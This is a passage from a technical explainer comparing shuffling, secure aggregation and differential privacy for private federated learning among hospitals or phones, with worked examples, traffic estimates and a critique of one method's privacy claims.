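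There are 1,680 ways to deal nine shares to three clients and only 100 possible sets of values with this total, so each set has about 17 groupings on average. *Scalable and Differentially Private Distributed Aggregation in the Shuffled Model* (Ghazi, Pagh and Velingker, 2019) gives this as the reason the method works. With enough shares, every set of values with the right total has almost the same number of groupings, so the server can infer almost nothing about the values beyond their total.

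Real parameters are decimals and can be negative, so clients multiply them by a power of ten, round them, and add q to any negative result, which turns −3 into q − 3. They also have to choose q large enough that the true total can't wrap around.

### How many shares are enough

Security is usually measured by a parameter σ, which limits the statistical distance between the distributions of the shuffled lists to at most 2^(−σ) for any two sets of inputs with the same total. At σ = 40, if two such sets are equally likely, the server's chance of guessing which one produced the list exceeds 50% by less than one in a trillion.

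The original analysis required more shares as the number of clients grew, which is odd for a method that relies on a crowd. Balle, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Private Summation in the Multi-Message Shuffle Model*, proved that a larger crowd actually helps, and that it is enough for each of n clients to send

m = ⌈(2σ + log₂ q) / (log₂ n − log₂ e) + 2⌉

shares. The proof, which first appeared in Balle, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Summation from Shuffling*, needs at least 19 clients. For ten hospitals, the best available count comes from an older formula in Balle, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Summation with Multi-Message Shuffling*.

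| Clients | Size of the numbers | σ | Shares per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 64 bits | 80 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 64 bits | 80 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 32 bits | 40 | 12 |
| 10 | 32 bits | 40 | 127 |

The hospitals may not need 127 shares each. Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2019), in *Private Aggregation from Fewer Anonymous Messages*, found a lower limit by counting. If n clients send m shares each, there are at most n^(nm) ways to assign the shares to clients, while q^(n−1) sets of inputs have the same total. For ten hospitals and 32-bit numbers, eight shares each allow at most 10^80 assignments for about 5 × 10^86 sets of inputs. Most of those sets can't have produced the list of shares, so the server can rule them out. The minimum for ten hospitals is therefore between 9 and 127 shares each.

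Splitting long updates this way greatly increases the data each client sends. With 12 shares per parameter, the small image classifier's update would grow from 6.7 MB to about 80 MB before encryption for each of 10,000 clients. With 127 shares, it would grow to about 845 MB before encryption for each hospital. The shuffler also has to permute the shares of each parameter separately. If clients instead split the whole update at once and sent each share as one long vector, each of 10,000 clients would have to send about four million vectors, according to the counting argument.

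In these formulas, n counts only the clients that don't collude with the server. If the shuffler colludes, the server can add up each client's shares and recover its exact update, because the client has added no noise. If a client drops out before sending anything, its update is just left out of the sum, but if one of its shares gets lost, the total for that parameter becomes a random number.

Clients can send fewer messages if they only need differential privacy, rather than hiding everything but the sum. *Differentially Private Aggregation in the Shuffle Model* (2021) reduces this to nearly one message per number when there are many clients.

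### Shuffling ones and zeros

Athanasiou and colleagues proposed a different encoding to defend against source inference. A shuffled list of ones and zeros contains no information except the number of ones. A client with the value 4 could therefore send four ones, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The server would count the ones from all clients and learn only the total.

For a parameter with five digits after the decimal point, this would take about 200,000 bits. Athanasiou and colleagues shorten the rows with remainders:

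1. The client multiplies each parameter by 10^r, where r is the number of digits to keep, and drops the rest.
2. It divides the result by several small numbers, the moduli, which have no common factors, and keeps the remainders.
3. It writes each remainder as a row of ones followed by zeros, as long as the modulus.
4. For each parameter and each modulus, the shuffler mixes the bits of all the clients.
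5. The server counts the ones for each modulus and works out the total from the counts.

With the values 4, 2 and 3 and the moduli 3 and 5, the clients send these rows:

| Client | Value | Remainder modulo 3 | Row | Remainder modulo 5 | Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 100 | 4 | 11110 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 110 | 2 | 11000 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 000 | 3 | 11100 |

The server finds three ones among the first nine bits and nine ones among the other fifteen. Three leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, and nine leaves 4 when divided by 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, only one number from 0 to 14 has both remainders, which is 9.

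### More than the total

The example shows that the server learns slightly more than the total, although Athanasiou and colleagues state that their method reveals only the total. If all three clients had the value 3, the total would again be 9, but their remainders modulo 3 would all be 0, and the first batch would contain no ones instead of three. The server can therefore conclude from the three ones above that the values were not all 3.

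The leak is worse in the reverse case, where the values really are 3, 3 and 3. The first batch then contains no ones, so the server knows that every value is a multiple of 3. The only sets of such values with a total of 9 are (3, 3, 3), (6, 3, 0) and (9, 0, 0), in any order. Each of the last two would put only four ones in the second batch, but there are nine, so the server learns that every client's value is 3.

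The last step of the proof has a gap. Athanasiou and colleagues correctly prove that the shuffled bits reveal exactly as much as the sum of the remainders for each modulus. They then treat these sums as if the total determined them, but it determines only the remainder of each sum when divided by its modulus. The server can also work out how many times the modulus fits into each sum, which depends on the individual values.

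If the values are small, this extra information reveals how many clients had a negative value. The method encodes a negative number by subtracting its size from the modulus, so with a modulus of 17, a client with the value −3 sends 14. If every value is between −16 and 16, each negative one adds 17 to the sum of the remainders. The server also has the sum of the actual values, so it can calculate the number of negative ones from the difference. Many weights may be that small once they are rounded to a few digits.

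The leak is usually small. With ten clients, seven moduli and evenly spread remainders, the server learns up to about 13 bits about each parameter beyond its total, whereas ten five-digit values contain about 176 bits. Athanasiou and colleagues didn't test an attack that uses these counts, so it isn't clear how much they would help an attacker find a fingerprint. Split-and-mix avoids the problem because its shares are random, so their sum before division by q reveals almost nothing beyond the total.

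### Results and traffic

In the experiments with ten clients, the accuracy of source inference fell to 10%, the rate of random guessing, on every dataset and at every level of difference between the clients. Without protection, it had been 69.8% on newsgroup texts. The drop follows almost directly from the design, because the attack compares the clients' models, and the attacker now has only one model. A server that knows what each hospital specialises in can still guess where a record came from with better than chance accuracy, without looking at any update.

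Dropping digits reduces accuracy only slightly as long as enough remain. The newsgroup classifier reached 67.9% accuracy in ordinary training, 66.9% with four digits and 64.0% with three, but only 5.2% with two. On CIFAR-100, five digits gave about 53% instead of 55%.

Athanasiou and colleagues put the traffic for ten clients and five digits at 1.81 times that of ordinary training, or 58 bits per parameter instead of 32. Their own rule for preventing overflow requires the moduli to add up to at least 64, which makes the factor at least 2.

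Encryption adds far more traffic, and neither number includes it. If the shuffler has to move each bit separately without reading it, each bit needs its own encrypted message. In ElGamal encryption, a common choice for mix networks, an encrypted message consists of two numbers, typically 256 bits each. The 58 bits would then grow to 29,696, about 930 times the ordinary traffic. For the CIFAR-10 network with 940,362 parameters, each client would have to send about 3.5 GB per round.

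With a fully trusted shuffler, the factor drops to 1.03, because clients send the remainders as ordinary numbers and the shuffler writes out the ones and zeros itself. But such a shuffler can read every parameter of every client and could add them up itself.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation reaches the same goal without a shuffler. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which every pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so all the masks cancel in the sum.

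Suppose A, B and C again hold 4, 2 and 3 and calculate modulo 10. A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 5, and B and C share 8. A computes 4 + 7 + 5 = 16 and sends 6. B computes 2 − 7 + 8 and sends 3. C computes 3 − 5 − 8 = −10 and sends 0. The server adds the three numbers and gets 9, the sum of the original values. It knows who sent each number, but each one alone looks random.

The masks have to be as long as the update, but clients don't need to exchange them in full. Each pair of clients agrees on a short secret, and both expand it into the same long sequence of random-looking numbers.

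The difficult part is handling dropouts. If C loses its connection after agreeing on masks with A and B, those masks no longer cancel. Each client therefore gives every other client a share of its secret key in advance. Any t clients can reconstruct the key, but fewer than t learn nothing about it. When C drops out, the server collects t shares of C's key, reconstructs C's masks and removes them from the sum.

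But if C's message was merely late, the server would have both the message and the masks, and could read C's update. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and shares out the secret behind that one too. The other clients help the server remove a client's second mask if its message arrived, or its pairwise masks if it didn't, but never both.

For 16-bit numbers, Bonawitz and colleagues measured 1.73 times the traffic of sending the updates openly with 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, and 1.98 times with 16,384 clients and 16.8 million parameters. Most of the increase comes from the extra bits needed to hold the sum. Adding 1,024 16-bit numbers requires 26 bits for the total, which alone increases traffic by a factor of 1.63. An earlier version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients.

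### Shuffling against secure aggregation

Athanasiou and colleagues argue that shuffling requires less trust than secure aggregation. If secure aggregation uses a threshold just above half the clients, a group of that size could collude with the server and unmask anyone's update. A chain of mixes needs only one honest mix, so if each hospital runs its own mix in the chain, it has to trust only itself.

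To compare communication under equal trust, they raise the threshold of secure aggregation to n − 1 and count a full share of every parameter for every other client. For 1,000 clients and eight digits, secure aggregation then takes 36,926 bits per parameter, compared with 160 for their own method.

This comparison is unfair to secure aggregation. Bonawitz and colleagues split only short keys and seeds into shares, never the update, and *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2022) describes sharing the seeds as the practice of the leading protocols. A client sends one share of each short secret to every other client whether the threshold is half the clients or nearly all of them, so raising the threshold leaves the traffic per parameter almost unchanged. The table gives estimates for ten clients and five digits, excluding encryption and the small, fixed amount of traffic needed to exchange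 keys.

| Method | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32 |
| Secure aggregation with masks | 21 |
| Shuffled bits | 58 to 64 |
| Split-and-mix, 99 shares at σ = 40 | about 2,080 |

Secure aggregation needs only 21 bits because that is enough to hold the sum of ten five-digit numbers. Ordinary training would also need fewer than 32 bits if it kept only five digits.

The objection about dropouts is more serious. With a threshold of n − 1, the server can't finish the round if more than one client is missing. Athanasiou and colleagues say that a mix network could still deliver its output if all but one of its servers failed. But in the layered encryption they use as their example, only the missing server could remove its layer, so the clients would have to re-encrypt their messages for the remaining servers and resend them.

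The advantage in trust is also smaller than it looks, because every client needs at least one other honest client, even if it runs its own mix. If nine of ten hospitals collude with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the tenth hospital's update. No protocol that reveals the exact sum can prevent this.

Ghazi, Pagh and Velingker make a better case for shuffling when there are very many clients. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every client has to set up keys with every other client, so total communication grows with the square of the number of clients. Split-and-mix takes a single round, and a client doesn't need to know who else takes part. This is an advantage with thousands of phones, provided somebody operates a shuffler they can trust. Ten hospitals form only 45 pairs, so setting up the keys is no great burden, and secure aggregation seems the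 better choice.

### Clients as the shuffler

Even methods that rely on shuffling may not need a trusted shuffler. In *Amplification by Shuffling without Shuffling*, Balle, Bell and Gascón (2023) have the clients shuffle encrypted messages, which the server passes between them. The n messages form a grid of √n rows and √n columns. Clients shuffle each row separately, then each column. Each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it didn't replace any messages, and a committee of clients holds the key for decrypting the result.

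Two passes amplify the privacy that local noise provides, even though the order they produce isn't perfectly random. As with a perfect shuffle, ε falls as 1/√n, but the proven bound grows with e^(5ε0/2) instead of e^(ε0/2). That factor is about 7 times larger at ε0 = 1 and nearly 3,000 times larger at ε0 = 4. Some of this gap may come from a loose proof, but the same paper shows that two passes are weaker than a perfect shuffle when the local noise is weak.

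Split-and-mix also stays secure under this imperfect shuffle if there are at least 361 clients. For 10,000 clients, 32-bit numbers and σ = 40, the number of shares rises from 12 to 17. *Differentially Private Aggregation via Imperfect Shuffling* (2023) studies a more general kind of imperfect shuffler and also finds that clients can compensate by sending more messages. The number of messages grows like e^(4γ), where γ measures how far the shuffler is from perfect.

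The method suits short messages best. With 33,000 clients, a third of them colluding with the server and none dropping out, each client sends 5 KB on average to shuffle 128-bit messages, and the protocol takes 35 rounds of communication. A 6.7 MB update is as long as about 416,000 of these messages.

### What the server can no longer check

Hiding the separate updates also hides sabotage. In split-and-mix, a single dishonest client can shift the result by any amount, as Balle and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper. In the example, A could add 5 to one of its shares, and the server would get a total of 4 instead of 9 with no sign that anything was wrong. A client in secure aggregation could do the same by adding 5 to its masked value.

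A system can limit the damage by checking the size of each input without reading it. Prio, which splits each client's data between several servers, rejects values outside the allowed range, according to Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues. When they wrote in 2019, nobody had found a way to do this for sums computed by shuffling. A range check also can't catch careful sabotage. In tests by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, clients trained a digit classifier to label 4s as 7s, and they could have kept every parameter within a normal range while doing so.

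To detect that kind of attack, the server has to compare updates with one another, which is also how it finds fingerprints. No rule can let the server identify unusual updates while hiding from it which ones they are.

Other rules for combining updates also fail if they need more than the sum. Krum fails even when the shuffler moves single parameters. Shuffling shares or bits also rules out taking the median of each parameter, which resists a few extreme values.

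Athanasiou and colleagues suggest a compromise in which clients secretly form small groups, and the server learns the sum for each group and takes the median across groups. In a test on MNIST with ten clients in pairs, accuracy was 97.2%, compared with about 98% for the ordinary median. They report that source inference stayed at 10%. But they report no test against a server with a shadow dataset, which could score the five pairs just as it scores single updates and could probably find the pair that contains its target.

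Pairing also weakens the median's resistance to sabotage, because one bad update corrupts the sum of its pair. Suppose four of the ten clients are dishonest. An ordinary median still has six honest values out of ten. If the pairs form at random, there is a 95% chance that at least three of the five contain a dishonest client, which makes the median unreliable. Larger groups hide each client better but weaken the median's resistance further.

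### What the sum still reveals

The sum is computed from the clients' data, so it can still reveal something about them. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that, with secure aggregation, a keyboard app's server may learn that at least one user in the round typed a certain word, but not who did. This is harmless for a common word, but if the word is the name of a rare disease and the clients are ten hospitals, the server's operator may be able to guess which hospital it came from.

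The server can also try to reconstruct training data from the sum. Athanasiou and colleagues tested an early attack of this kind, which works on batches of at most eight pictures. When ten clients with one picture each revealed only the sum of their updates, the attack's error rose from 0.0003 to 0.98, and the reconstructed pictures became unrecognisable.

This test is not very reassuring, because newer attacks can handle larger batches. If every client takes a single training step, the weighted sum of their gradients is the gradient of one large batch. Ten clients with 12 pictures each would make a batch of 120. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered nearly all the pictures from a slightly larger batch with an untrained network. The server would then have the pictures but not know whose they were, unless the pictures themselves revealed it.

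*SRATTA* (2023) presents an attack on secure aggregation between institutions, in which an honest-but-curious server tries to attribute training samples to the clients they came from. This is a kind of source inference that uses only the sums of the updates.

Even when secure aggregation works perfectly in every round, the server can sometimes recover individual updates by combining the sums from several rounds. Suppose clients A, B and C always send 4, 2 and 3, but only two of them take part in each round. The server receives A + B = 6, A + C = 7 and B + C = 5. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2A = 8, so A is 4, B is 2 and C is 3.

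*Gradient Disaggregation* applies this to real updates. Each round gives one equation, in which the sum is known and the clients' updates are unknown. The server keeps the model fixed for many rounds so that each client's update stays nearly the same. It also needs to know who took part in each round. If it doesn't have this information, it can search for a pattern of participation that fits both the sums and device statistics on how often each client participated.

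A server that freezes the model to run this attack is no longer honest-but-curious, although a model that barely changes late in training might give an honest-but-curious server a similar opportunity. *SRATTA* points out two other obstacles to the attack when institutions train together. They usually all take part in every round, so the equations are all the same, and each step may use only a small part of a client's data, so the client's updates vary. However, if one of ten hospitals misses a round while the model is barely changing, the difference between that round's sum and the next is roughly that hospital's update.

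A malicious server can attack more directly by sending different clients different models, chosen so that only the target's gradient remains in the sum. *SRATTA* excludes this attack by assuming that the protocol stops the server from controlling which model each client gets. Clients who don't trust the server would have to check this themselves, for instance by comparing the models they received.

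### Adding noise to the sum

Differential privacy limits all of these attacks, and it takes much less noise when the server sees only the sum of the updates, because then only the total noise matters and each client can add a small part of it. With local noise, each client has to add enough to hide its update by itself. In their 2019 paper on multi-message shuffling, Balle and colleagues have clients add random whole numbers that sum to exactly the noise a trusted server would have used.

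In the earlier example with the image classifier and 10,000 clients, dividing the noise this way would reduce its length in the average from 96 to about 0.96. Clients have to add somewhat more noise if some of them may drop out or collude with the server, since colluders can subtract their own share.

Girgis and Diggavi (2023), in *Multi-Message Shuffled Privacy in Federated Learning*, combine noise with shuffled bits. Each client writes a number in binary, flips each digit with a certain probability, and sends each position through its own shuffler. An error in the first digit harms the sum most, so that digit gets the largest part of the privacy budget and the least noise. Each later digit gets about 37% less of the budget than the one before. The server learns the noisy number of ones at every position, which is more than the total, but here the privacy guarantee covers the extra information.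 Girgis and Diggavi prove that the method needs less communication than secure aggregation for an error of the same order.

Dividing the noise doesn't help small groups enough. For ten hospitals, the same protection would add noise of length 960 to the average. That is a third of what local noise would leave, but still far too much to train with. The hospitals would have to train far fewer parameters or accept a guarantee that covers only individual patients' records.
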